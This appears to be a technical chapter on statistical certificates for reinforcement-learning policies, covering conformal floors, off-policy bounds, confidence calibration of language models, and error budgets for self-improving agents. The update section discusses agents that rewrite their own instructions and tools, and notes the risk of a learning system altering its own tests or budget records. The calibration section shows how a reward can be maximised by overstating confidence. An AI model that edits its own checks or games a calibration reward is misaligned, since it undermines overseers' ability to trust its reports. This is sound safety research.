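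Ensemble methods train several models from different random starting points and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. If the log has no records of some action, all the models have to extrapolate. They learned from the same records and usually share a design, so they may make similar errors, which makes their agreement poor evidence that they are right.

### A floor for the next episode

Conformal prediction gives a floor for a single future return without assuming any shape for the return distribution. In the simplest version, the tester freezes the policy, runs 99 episodes and sorts their returns. The tenth-lowest return is a 90 per cent floor for the next episode's return.

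The proof requires the 99 episodes and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 returns is equally likely. Independent runs under fixed conditions are exchangeable, but runs of a robot that is wearing out are not. If there are no ties, the next return is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls below the floor only if it is among the ten lowest, which has a 10 per cent chance. Ties can only make this less likely.

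For n episodes and an error probability α, the floor is the kth-lowest return, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. A 90 per cent floor needs at least nine episodes, and a 99 per cent floor needs at least 99. More episodes make the floor steadier but do not move it towards the average return, because the next episode is just as variable as before.

A single floor for all situations can be lower than necessary for some of them if, for example, long routes always score less than short ones. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to train a prediction model on separate data and calibrate its errors. The tester computes how far each of the 99 returns fell short of its prediction. The floor for the next route is its predicted return minus the tenth-largest shortfall. A bad model lowers the floor but doesn't invalidate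 it.

#### What the 90 per cent averages over

The guarantee holds on average over situations. The floor can hold for 90 per cent of the hospital's deliveries yet fail for every delivery through a crowded lobby, if those make up the other 10 per cent. Taufiq and colleagues explain that earlier work proved no method can guarantee exact coverage in every situation without further assumptions. The hospital can calibrate lobby routes separately if it has enough test runs on them.

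The guarantee also averages over the calibration episodes. For one particular set of 99, the probability that the next return reaches the tenth-lowest could easily be 85 or 95 per cent. A hospital that will use one floor for thousands of deliveries may want 95 per cent confidence that it covers at least 90 per cent of them. The floor must then be the fifth-lowest of the 99 returns instead of the tenth. This stricter guarantee has the same two-level form as Schnitzer and colleagues' certificates for new corridors.

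### Conformal floors from logged data

When the logged outcomes come from another policy, they are no longer exchangeable with the next outcome. Taufiq and colleagues restore the guarantee for problems with one decision per episode by weighting the logged outcomes.

1. Split the log. Use one part to model the outcomes for each context and action, and to estimate the logging probabilities if they are unknown.
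2. In the other part, give each record a score for how badly its outcome fits the prediction. Its weight is the probability of that outcome under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy, given the context.
3. For a new patient, consider each possible outcome in turn. Compute its weight and add it to the total, as though it belonged to a record with an infinitely bad score. Find the cut-off at which the records with scores up to that point make up 90 per cent of the total weight.
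4. Keep the outcomes whose scores do not exceed their cut-offs. These form the prediction set for that patient.

These weights depend on outcomes instead of actions, which makes them less extreme. In the clinic, the chance of success is 0.70 under "always B" and 0.52 under the current policy. Each recorded success therefore has a weight of about 1.35 and each failure 0.625, whichever treatment the patient received. Ordinary importance weights would be 10 for patients on B and 0 for the rest.

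With exact weights, the prediction set contains the outcome at least 90 per cent of the time. With estimated weights, the guarantee falls by half the weights' average absolute error, so an average error of 0.1 reduces it to 85 per cent. A user can't calculate this reduction from the log because the true weights are unknown. The method also requires overlap and no unmeasured confounding.

Taufiq and colleagues tested it on a simulated problem with four actions and 5,000 calibration records, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table compares a target policy identical to the logging policy with the target policy they tried that differed most from it.

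| Method (90% target) | Coverage, same policy | Coverage, different policy | Interval length, different policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal | 0.90 | 0.91 | 10.0 |
| Conformal without weights | 0.90 | 0.85 | 9.0 |
| Sampling outcomes from the fitted model | 0.90 | 0.87 | 8.3 |
| Quantiles from importance weights | 0.89 | 0.94 | 43.1 |

The last method gives every context the same interval, which is one reason its intervals are so long. On real data about the relevance of recommended websites, the weighted method's coverage stayed between 0.89 and 0.91 for all five target policies. Without weights, coverage rose from 0.91 to 0.96 as the policies became more different, whereas it had fallen in the simulation. Ignoring a change of policy can therefore make intervals either too narrow or too wide.

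*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) addresses the problem that coverage is averaged over calibration data. With high probability over the draw of the log, its intervals reach the required coverage for that particular log. A certificate for one hospital with one log needs this kind of guarantee.

#### Long and endless episodes

Weights for whole episodes multiply over time, as in importance sampling. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) selects a subset of the records instead of weighting them all. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider this method largely limited to short episodes with few possible actions. They extend conformal prediction to tasks with no fixed end, where nobody observes a complete return.

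The method first trains a model that predicts the whole distribution of returns from each state. For each calibration state, it then combines the next k recorded rewards with a random draw from the model's predicted return distribution for the state reached after them. The score is the distance between this "pseudo-return" and the model's predicted average. To correct for the change of policy, the method samples calibration records in proportion to weights that cover only those k steps. It repeats the sampling 50 times and keeps the return values that fall in enough of the resulting intervals.

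The guarantee is asymptotic. As calibration data accumulate, coverage is at least

1 − α − ½ × (average absolute error of the weights) − √(2Lγᵏ W),

where L is the highest probability density of the return, γ is the discount factor and W measures the error in the predicted return distributions. The theorem assumes that the recorded state is complete, the environment doesn't change, and the logging policy gives every action a probability above some fixed minimum.

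The last term can be large. In the simplest test problem of Gan and colleagues, γ is 0.8 and L is at most about 0.24. If W is 0.1 and the weights are perfect, the theorem guarantees coverage of only about 70 per cent for k = 1 and 77 per cent for k = 5. Reducing the last term to one percentage point takes 28 steps, and each weight is then a product over all 28.

The measured coverage was much better than this. Gan and colleagues used 400 recorded episodes of 30 steps for a two-state problem and 200 for a problem with continuous states, and repeated each experiment 50 times. Coverage was close to the 90 per cent target for every k from 1 to 5, and a mountain-car test gave a similar result. Intervals taken directly from the model's predicted returns had coverage below 90 per cent, so those predictions were poorly calibrated.

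The policy changes in these tests were small, however. In the two-state problem, the probability of switching state went from 0.4 to 0.5 in one state and from 0.8 to 0.7 in the other. Even over five steps, the mean squared weight is below 1.4. The results are encouraging for small policy changes but provide little evidence about large ones.

### Measuring confidence in single decisions

A reliability diagram groups decisions by stated confidence and plots the share that were right in each group. For a calibrated policy, the points lie on the diagonal. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90 per cent confidence in 60 answers, of which 42 (70 per cent) are right, and 60 per cent confidence in the other 40, of which 24 (60 per cent) are right. The second group lies on the diagonal, but the first is 20 percentage points below it.

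The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. Small groups produce gaps by chance. With 50 answers at a confidence of 0.7, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 0.05.

A low ECE doesn't mean that the confidence is informative. As Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a model that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. In the example, it would state 66 per cent for every answer, which doesn't indicate which answers to trust. AUROC measures the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for the model that always states 66 per cent and about 0.55 for the original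 one.

The Brier score is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The score depends on both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The original model scores 0.246 and the constant one 0.224. If the original model's stated confidence in its first group were 70 per cent instead of 90, it would score 0.222.

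### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers train language models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The usual reward is z. If the model also states a confidence c, this reward does not depend on whether c is accurate.

A method called RLCR, by Damani and colleagues, uses the reward z − (c − z)² instead. Suppose an answer is right with probability p. The expected penalty is

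p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)².

The average score is highest when c = p, so the best confidence to state is the true probability of being right. The maximum is p², which rises with p, so being right more often still raises the score. If p is 0.6, stating 60 per cent gives an average score of 0.36, while stating 100 per cent gives 0.20.

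#### Overconfidence after training on correctness

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on mathematics problems with a reward for correctness alone made it more overconfident. They used GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. During training, the model's average confidence, measured by the probability it gave its own answers, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

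The results on five sets of competition problems are less clear. Ma and colleagues measured overconfidence by counting only the groups in which confidence exceeded accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for confidence based on the model's probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for confidence the model stated in words. The ECE fell for both, partly because accuracy rose. The overconfidence figures also don't match the printed formula, since under that formula overconfidence can't exceed the ECE, yet the trained model's probabilities have a reported overconfidence of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248.

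Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and measured its stated confidence on eight mathematics tests and eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Training on correctness alone reduced the ECE slightly on the mathematics tests and increased it on the others. Together, the two papers show that such training doesn't remove severe overconfidence, but not that it always makes the overconfidence worse.

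#### Separating confidence from correctness

Ma and colleagues argue that combining correctness and calibration in a single reward makes the two goals conflict. If an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, training that makes right answers more likely also raises its average confidence, which is already too high. Their method, DCPO, has the model write its answer first and then its confidence. It rewards the words of the answer only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration.

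Averaged over the five mathematics tests, DCPO was 60.8 per cent accurate, with an ECE of 0.128. RLCR was 56.5 per cent accurate, with almost the same ECE, 0.139. The model trained on correctness alone was 57.4 per cent accurate when it also stated a confidence, with an ECE of 0.372. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from adding a calibration reward at all, while separating the rewards mainly helped accuracy. The evidence that RLCR reduces accuracy is mixed. It scored 7 points lower than correctness-only training on the AIME 2024 competition, which has only 30 problems, but Wang and colleagues found it slightly more accurate on average.

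DCPO's calibration reward also has a theoretical flaw. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that combines the success rate on the question with whether this particular answer was right. Suppose the two are weighted equally, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time but its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The target is then about 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average absolute difference is smallest at a confidence of 0.85, so the model gets the highest reward by overstating its confidence. With a squared penalty, the best confidence would be 0.70. The paper's optimality theorem assumes a scoring rule that rewards stating the true probability, which absolute error does not do.

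Wang and colleagues identify a different obstacle, which is that models rarely state low confidence before this training. For each of three models, fewer than 5 per cent of answers had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the values a model produces, so it rarely reinforces a low one. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

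Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set confidence targets using the same kind of mix as DCPO. They train on equal numbers of answers for each target value so that the model learns to use the whole confidence scale. All the answers are used to train the model's confidence, but only the correct ones are used to train its reasoning.

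| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.182 |

Even the best result has an ECE about twice as high on other subjects as on mathematics. A developer who measures calibration on one kind of question can't assume it carries over to another.

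### Using confidence in a certificate

Confidence is most useful for deciding when a policy should abstain or hand the decision to a person. Suppose a treatment policy refers a patient to a doctor whenever its confidence is below 90 per cent. In a test on 1,000 patients, it decides 600 cases itself and makes three errors. Its error rate in those cases has a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1.3 per cent. This bound is valid even if the confidence is badly calibrated, because it comes from counting errors. Calibration helps the developer choose a sensible threshold, and how well the confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones determines how many cases the policy can keep.

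The developer has to fix the threshold before the test or correct for having chosen it on the same data. The certificate should also state that the policy referred 40 per cent of patients, since a policy that refers everyone makes no errors. If the hospital wants to know how patients will fare overall, the test has to include the doctors' decisions, and the doctors may do worse than usual on the hard cases the policy refers to them.

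A policy can be perfectly calibrated and still perform poorly, for example if it is right half the time and always states 50 per cent confidence. Its average confidence can be used to estimate its success rate, which is always at least the average confidence minus the ECE. But a certificate based on this would need an upper bound on the ECE in the conditions of use, and the tester could get that only by checking which decisions were right. Those checks would bound the success rate directly, without using the stated confidence.

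## Certificates for policies that keep learning

If a developer retrains the delivery robot overnight, the old certificate doesn't cover the new policy. The hospital could reweight the old logged runs, but the bound would be looser, and an ordinary bound would hold only if the developer hadn't retrained the robot on those runs.

When a policy keeps learning, people are also tempted to keep checking its results. Suppose the hospital computes the ordinary 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson bound after every 500 runs and accepts the robot as soon as the bound is below 1 per cent. The robot passes if it has failed at most once after 500 runs, four times after 1,000, eight after 1,500, 12 after 2,000 or 16 after 2,500. A robot that fails just over 1 per cent of the time has at most a 4 per cent chance of passing any given check, but its chance of passing at least one of the five is about 10 per cent,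 twice the stated 5 per cent error. If the checks never stopped, a robot that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time would eventually pass.

### A certificate before every episode

Dann and colleagues designed policy certificates for an algorithm that changes its policy after every episode. Before each episode, the algorithm outputs an interval for its policy's value and an upper bound on how far that value falls below the best policy's. An operator who finds either figure unsatisfactory can take over or, in a customer-service system, charge less for that episode.

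For problems with a finite number of states and actions, the algorithm works as follows.

1. From all episodes so far, compute the average reward and the observed frequency of each next state for every state and action.
2. Work backwards from the last decision. For each state and action, compute an optimistic estimate by adding a margin for uncertainty, and a pessimistic one by subtracting it. The margin shrinks as records accumulate.
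3. In each state, choose the action with the highest optimistic estimate.
4. Report the chosen policy's pessimistic and optimistic values at the starting state as the interval. The width of the interval is the ceiling on the distance from the best policy.

The width can serve as that ceiling because the optimistic value is at least the best policy's value and the pessimistic value is at most the chosen policy's value. As in pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm can choose and evaluate the policy on the same records, but here the margins must also cover every episode.

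In the clinic, treatment B succeeded for 70 of 100 patients and treatment A for 450 of 900. With Hoeffding margins for a single episode, the optimistic estimates are 0.85 for B and 0.55 for A. The algorithm chooses B and certifies that its success rate is between 0.55 and 0.85. If only ten patients had received B and three had recovered, B's optimistic estimate would be 0.77, so the algorithm would still choose B, which would provide more data about it. The certified interval would then run from 0 to 0.77, so the doctors would know before treating the next patient that B's success rate could be very low.

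Doctors who override every episode with a wide interval may never collect the records that would narrow it.

#### What IPOC adds

Dann and colleagues call their guarantee IPOC, for "individual policy certificates". It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certificates for all episodes are correct. Vacuous intervals would meet this requirement, so IPOC also limits either the sum of the reported distances or the number of episodes in which the distance exceeds any given threshold.

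Older guarantees don't identify the bad episodes. Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy. A regret of 100 over 10,000 patients could mean a loss of 0.01 for each patient, or a loss of 1 for 100 of them and nothing for the rest. Some PAC guarantees limit the number of bad episodes without identifying which ones they are, and others apply only after learning has finished. The IPOC guarantee that limits how often certificates exceed a threshold implies all of these older guarantees.

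The certificates also improved learning. The gap between the two estimates measures the uncertainty in the algorithm's estimates of future values, and using it to set the margins led to better theoretical bounds. In simulations with 20 states and four actions, the algorithm reached a good policy faster than two leading alternatives.

#### Sudden drops in performance

Dann and colleagues tested a second algorithm on a simulated problem with ten states, 40 actions and five decisions per episode. Rewards depended on ten numbers describing the context, such as facts about a customer. After two million episodes, contexts that had been rare became common. The gap between the policy's performance and the best policy's jumped, and so did the certificates. The gap and the certificates had a correlation of 0.94 over all four million episodes.

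A test with one decision per episode gave a correlation of 0.88. When the certified distance was above 0.2, the true distance was also above 0.2 in just over 42 per cent of cases. More than half of an operator's interventions would therefore have been unnecessary if the operator had intervened whenever the certified distance was above 0.2.

The first test changed only the mix of contexts. The average reward for each action in a given context stayed the same, as the certificates assume. The certificates can reveal a shift to unfamiliar customers, but if familiar customers begin to respond differently, the interval can stay narrow even though it is wrong, because it still relies on the old records.

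#### Small or linear problems

The margins in the version for finite problems include a term of 45SH²φ², where S is the number of states, H is the number of decisions and φ shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. With ten states, 40 actions, five decisions and δ = 0.05, getting this term below 0.05 takes about 2.2 million visits to a state–action pair. The paper's appendix gives tighter margins, but they still require a count for every pair.

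The algorithm for problems with contexts assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Steier recommends deploying a policy only when its certificate falls below the required tolerance, but warns that applying linear guarantees to arbitrary neural-network features can create false confidence. Even when the linearity assumption holds, Dann and colleagues show that the algorithm can keep issuing large certificates indefinitely, though less and less often.

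### Bounds that hold at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals [L_t, U_t], one for each sample size t, such that

P( L_t ≤ V(π) ≤ U_t for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary confidence interval contains the true value with the stated probability only at a sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence extends that guarantee to all sample sizes at once, so a tester can check the result after every record, stop when the answer is clear, or extend an inconclusive test.

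The betting method of Ryu and colleagues already has this property, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that the gambler's balance ever reaches 20 units in a fair game, however often the analyst checks it.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) develops confidence sequences for problems with one decision per episode. The logging policy may learn from earlier data, provided that it records its action probabilities and gives a nonzero probability to every action the target policy might take. These conditions allow some randomised learning algorithms but exclude those that always pick the action with the highest optimistic estimate. The analyst doesn't need to know the largest possible importance weight.

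The table compares 95 per cent floors for "always B" in the clinic, where the estimate is 0.70. The larger log has the same proportions as the original.

| Method | Valid | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | At one fixed sample size | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Empirical Bernstein | At one fixed sample size | 0.395 | 0.62 |
| Betting, averaged over constant bets | At every sample size | 0.44 | 0.60 |
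| Closed formula of Waudby-Smith and colleagues | At every sample size | 0.28 | 0.58 |

(The closed formula appears to contain a stray square. Without it, the last row would be about 0.36 and 0.59.)

Betting subtracts about twice as much from the estimate as the binomial bound does, so a tester would need at least four times as many records to get the same floor. Its floor is slightly lower than empirical Bernstein's on the larger log and higher on the smaller one. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) also reports that its sequences were not much wider than existing intervals for a fixed sample size, but it has no theory of their width.

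Waudby-Smith and colleagues use these sequences for "gated deployment". The existing policy stays in place while the analyst monitors a floor on the new policy's value, and the new policy replaces it once that floor exceeds the existing policy's value. If the existing policy's value is not known, the analyst can use a sequence for the difference between the two values instead.

*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) applies the method to several candidate policies at once. Each of m candidates gets a confidence sequence with error probability δ/m, and the analyst discards a candidate when its upper bound falls below another's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the analyst never discards the best candidate. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of m, but roughly quadruples when the gap between the best two candidates halves.

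#### When the value changes

Molitor assumes that each policy's value stays constant, which the betting sequences also require. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the value changed abruptly after 1,000 records and the betting interval no longer contained it. Their alternative method bounds the policy's average value so far, no matter how the value has changed.

The average responds slowly to change. Suppose B succeeds for 70 per cent of the first 1,000 patients and then, because the illness has become resistant, for only 40 per cent. The average so far doesn't fall to the old policy's 52 per cent until another 1,500 patients have received B. An analyst who relied on the average would react too late, even if they knew it exactly. Monitoring therefore requires recent data as well as a valid bound on the whole history.

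### An error budget for updates

Confidence sequences let us check one policy any number of times, but each update creates a new policy and another chance of a false approval. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) divide a total error probability δ among the updates. (A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving the change useful.) If the kth test has an error probability of at most α_k, given all earlier events, and the α_k add up to at most δ, then by the union bound the probability of ever accepting a bad update is at most δ. This holds even if earlier test results influenced later candidates.

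One possible schedule is α_k = δ/(k(k + 1)), which always leaves part of δ for later candidates. The table shows how many failure-free runs each candidate needs with this schedule to establish a failure rate of at most 1 per cent when δ = 0.05.

| Test | Error probability | Failure-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single test, no later updates | 0.05 | 299 |
| 1st | 0.025 | 368 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 766 |
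| 100th | 0.000005 | 1,216 |

A hospital that plans exactly ten tests can instead give each an error probability of 0.005, which requires 528 failure-free runs.

Wu and colleagues tested update rules on settings for a numerical integration program, where they could calculate the true effect of every change. They simulated 2,000 histories, each with 40 rounds of proposed changes. One rule adopted any change that looked better on eight sampled problems. At an error tolerance of 0.001, one of two tolerances tested, this rule accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of the histories.

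#### Limiting the share of bad updates

A limit on the probability of even one false approval becomes strict after many updates, so it may reject useful ones. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) instead limit the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad. Their method, TRUST, relaxes the acceptance threshold as it accepts more updates, and a language model helps decide how much of the allowed error to allocate to each candidate.

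TRUST was tested on language-model agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools for question answering and programming. When the agents accepted every update with a higher validation score, on average 45.59 per cent of accepted updates were no better than the versions they replaced. With TRUST, the share was 2.78 per cent. The agents were not reinforcement-learning policies. TRUST's guarantee also requires the user to specify a limit on the bias from reusing validation tasks.

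This kind of guarantee suits updates that are easy to reverse. If a hospital accepts 100 updates and the expected share of unacceptable ones is 5 per cent, five could be unacceptable, and one might be enough to injure someone.

TRUST also allows small losses. If each update may be up to one percentage point worse than the last, ten correctly approved updates can add up to a loss of almost ten points. This gradual decline is called bio-creep, and Wu and colleagues note that Jean Feng and others studied it in medical prediction models in 2021. A hospital can prevent it by also comparing every proposed update with the original baseline and a fixed minimum.

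*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) replaces the budget with a single validation argument that covers every permitted model. An edit must improve the validation score by a set margin and keep the model's complexity within a fixed limit. The margin must be larger for more complex models, so it can be hard to meet for large neural networks.

### The operating procedure

For the delivery robot, the hospital could proceed as follows.

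1. Fix the total error probability, the schedule for dividing it, the baseline, the acceptance threshold and the monitoring rule.
2. Let the developer train and compare candidates on existing data, then choose one and freeze it.
3. Record the error probability assigned to this test before seeing any results. A failed or interrupted test uses up its share.
4. Test the candidate on fresh runs. If it doesn't pass, keep the current version.
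5. Release exactly the version tested, and monitor it with a separate error budget.
6. If the monitor raises an alarm, return to the baseline. Any repaired version counts as a new candidate.

The learning system must not be able to alter the tests, the failure definition or the record of the budget, and Wu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that it cannot. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines a similar budget with tests that allow repeated looks, but calls the combination "an empirical construct we do not prove safe". One difficulty is that releasing an update can change the situations in which the system operates, and therefore the conditions of the next test. Regulators may also restrict which updates a hospital can release without a new approval.

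#### When to go back

A floor computed only from post-release runs starts at zero, so a rule that withdrew the robot whenever this floor was below the requirement would withdraw every version on its first day. The hospital can instead rely on the release certificate until new runs give strong evidence against it.

A simple betting game can monitor a robot's failure rate. A gambler starts with one unit. Each failed run triples her money and each successful run multiplies it by 97/99 (about 0.98). If the robot fails 1 per cent of the time, the game is fair, so the chance that she ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 per cent. If the failure rate is 3 per cent from the start, she reaches 20 units after roughly 250 runs.

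This monitor is slow to detect a rise in the failure rate after the robot has performed well for a long time. If the robot first completes 1,000 runs at a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, the gambler typically has less than a millionth of a unit left, and detecting a rise to 3 per cent then takes about 1,400 runs. The standard remedy, CUSUM, brings her back up to one unit whenever she has less. She will then eventually raise a false alarm, so the hospital controls how often this happens. With the alarm set at 10,000 units, false alarms are at least 10,000 runs apart on average, and detecting the rise takes about 700 runs.

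Returning to the baseline helps only if the update caused the problem. If new flooring makes every version of the robot slip, the baseline's certificate no longer applies either, and the hospital may have to stop the service.

### Late and missing outcomes

A monitor can't respond to outcomes that haven't happened yet. If a clinic treats 20 patients a day and learns after 60 days whether they recovered, 1,200 patients will have received the new treatment before the first full day's results arrive. Counting results as soon as they come in can also mislead, because recoveries may show up sooner than relapses. The clinic should therefore count only patients whose 60 days are over, including any it lost track of.

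In the meantime, it can monitor the patients' characteristics, the treatments chosen and the width of the policy's certificates. These can reveal unfamiliar patients or a software fault that changes the policy's choices, but not a treatment that has stopped working.

Once every patient receives B, the clinic has no new data on how patients would do on A. If recoveries fall from 70 to 50 per cent, the clinic can't tell whether B has become less effective or patients have become sicker. If patients are sicker, A might now do even worse than B. If it is ethically acceptable, the clinic could keep a random 5 per cent of patients on A, which would provide 500 current outcomes for A in every 10,000 patients. It could then monitor the difference between the treatments and have recent evidence on A, its fallback.

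Sometimes an easily obtained score is available for every case, but the true outcome is known only for cases that someone checks. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds one confidence sequence for the average score and another for the average error found by human audits, then combines them. If the average score puts the delivery success rate at 95 per cent, but the weighted audits show that the score is four points too high on average, the estimate is 91 per cent. The method requires bounded outcomes and known audit probabilities. An audit made only because someone complained has no known probability, so it can prompt an investigation but can't be used in the bound as a random audit.

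## Certificates under sensor noise, changed conditions and simulator error

Every bound described so far applies only to the conditions that produced its data, whether those were a hospital's corridors or a simulator. Importance sampling can extend a bound from one policy to another, but only within the same environment. To extend a bound to new conditions, a developer needs data from those conditions or an assumption that limits how much they differ from the original ones.

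### How far a simulator's error can spread

Suppose a simulator's transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Total variation distance measures the error at one step as the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real environment assign to the same set of next states. Let d be the largest such distance over all states and actions.

Now imagine running the policy in both environments side by side from the same starting state. We can match their random draws so that the two runs part at any given step with probability at most d. By step t, they have parted with probability at most td. Their rewards are identical until then and differ by at most R_max per step afterwards. With discount factor γ, the two values therefore differ by at most

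Σ γᵗ × td × R_max = γ R_max d / (1 − γ)², summing over all steps t.

With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, returns lie between 0 and 100. An error of d = 0.001 allows the values to differ by up to 9.9. An error of d = 0.01 allows a difference of up to 99, which is nearly the whole range, so even a simulator accurate to within one percentage point at every step provides almost no guarantee.

These two limits are looser than necessary because td eventually exceeds 1. Replacing td with 1 − (1 − d)ᵗ reduces them to 9.0 and 49.7, and no further reduction is possible in general. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls over. If the simulated robot never falls and the real one has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step, the simulated value is 100 and the real value is about 50.

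*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a version that averages d over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. This helps when the simulator is inaccurate only in situations the policy avoids. This version also adds a term for errors in the starting state.

#### Why developers seldom know d

To estimate d, a developer would repeat each action in each state many times on the real system and compare the outcomes with the simulator's probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.8 million trials of a single state–action pair to estimate the error to within 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence, even with only two possible outcomes.

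For continuous states, total variation is often the wrong measure. If a simulator always places the robot one millimetre from its true position, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, although the error may be harmless. Measures that account for physical distance avoid this problem, but they require a limit on how sharply the policy's value changes with position.

Simulators learned from logs also depend on overlap. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) points out that such a simulator is reliable only for actions the logging policy took.

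Instead, developers usually report how well simulated scores agree with a reference. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares a learned video simulator with a conventional physics simulator on eight robot policies, with 300 starting states for each. The learned simulator ranked all eight in the same order as the physics simulator, and its success rates differed by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most. Subtracting 7 points from a ninth policy's score would not give a guaranteed lower bound, because that policy may exploit a simulator error that the first eight did not encounter. The reference was also a simulator, so the comparison does not measure the gap between simulated and real-robot performance.

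Ranking policies is easier than certifying them. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) notes that a model that underestimates every policy's performance by the same amount still ranks the policies perfectly. The paper's method uses simulated runs to decide which comparisons to make first, but eliminates a policy only on the basis of real outcomes.

### Sensor errors of limited size

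Some certificates allow for errors in what the policy observes. If the true state is s and the policy observes s + e, the certificate must hold for every error e up to a stated size.

Randomised smoothing adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the observation before each decision. A sensor error then only shifts the mean of the noisy observation, so its distributions with and without the error overlap. If the error has size ε, the total variation distance between them is 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The probability of any event later in the episode can change by at most this amount.

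A sharper argument gives a higher guaranteed success rate. If the policy succeeds with probability p when the only noise is the noise added deliberately, it still succeeds with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). For p = 0.95, the guaranteed rate is 74 per cent when ε = σ and 36 per cent when ε = 2σ. The tester needs no learned model and can compute a lower confidence bound for p from ordinary runs with the deliberate noise switched on, then use that bound in the formula.

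Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved in 2021 that this kind of guarantee extends to whole episodes, where ε limits the total error across all steps. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so a sensor that is off by 0.05 at each of 400 steps has a total error of 1.

The certificate covers only the smoothed policy, so it no longer applies if a developer later switches the noise off. The noise can also worsen performance. In tests by GS and colleagues, 5 per cent sensor noise was enough to ruin the performance of a point vehicle that had otherwise passed.

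#### Floors that penalise risk

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend smoothing certificates from the expected return to an exponential utility,

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)], with β below zero,

where R is the return. For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so erratic returns lower it. At β = −0.01, the fast delivery robot that occasionally collides has a utility of about 60 and the slower one has a utility of 80, which reverses their ranking by expected return.

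To find a floor, they compute the worst utility among all distributions of episodes within a certain distance of the one observed without sensor errors. This reduces to choosing two numbers, which they do using a small batch of runs. They then apply Hoeffding's inequality to a larger batch, with an error probability of 1 per cent.

The tests covered two standard control tasks (landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole) and a machine that must be repaired before it breaks down. The error budgets ranged from 0 to 1. The paper plots the floors without listing their values, but the formula for the overlap shows how informative they can be. The table gives the share of probability that can shift to bad outcomes in the worst case when the budget is a sum of absolute errors.

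| Task | Added noise (σ) | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.05 | 68% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| CartPole | 0.2 | 20% | 79% | 99% |
| Machine replacement | 0.5 | 8% | 38% | 68% |

For Lunar Lander, the floor must therefore be close to the worst possible return over most of the range tested.

Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher floors than those trained on expected return, especially with large budgets. In Lunar Lander, the floors rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. In the machine problem, a cautious policy repairs the machine early, so a slightly wrong reading rarely changes its decision, but a very cautious one wastes money on repairs. A similar trade-off may explain these results.

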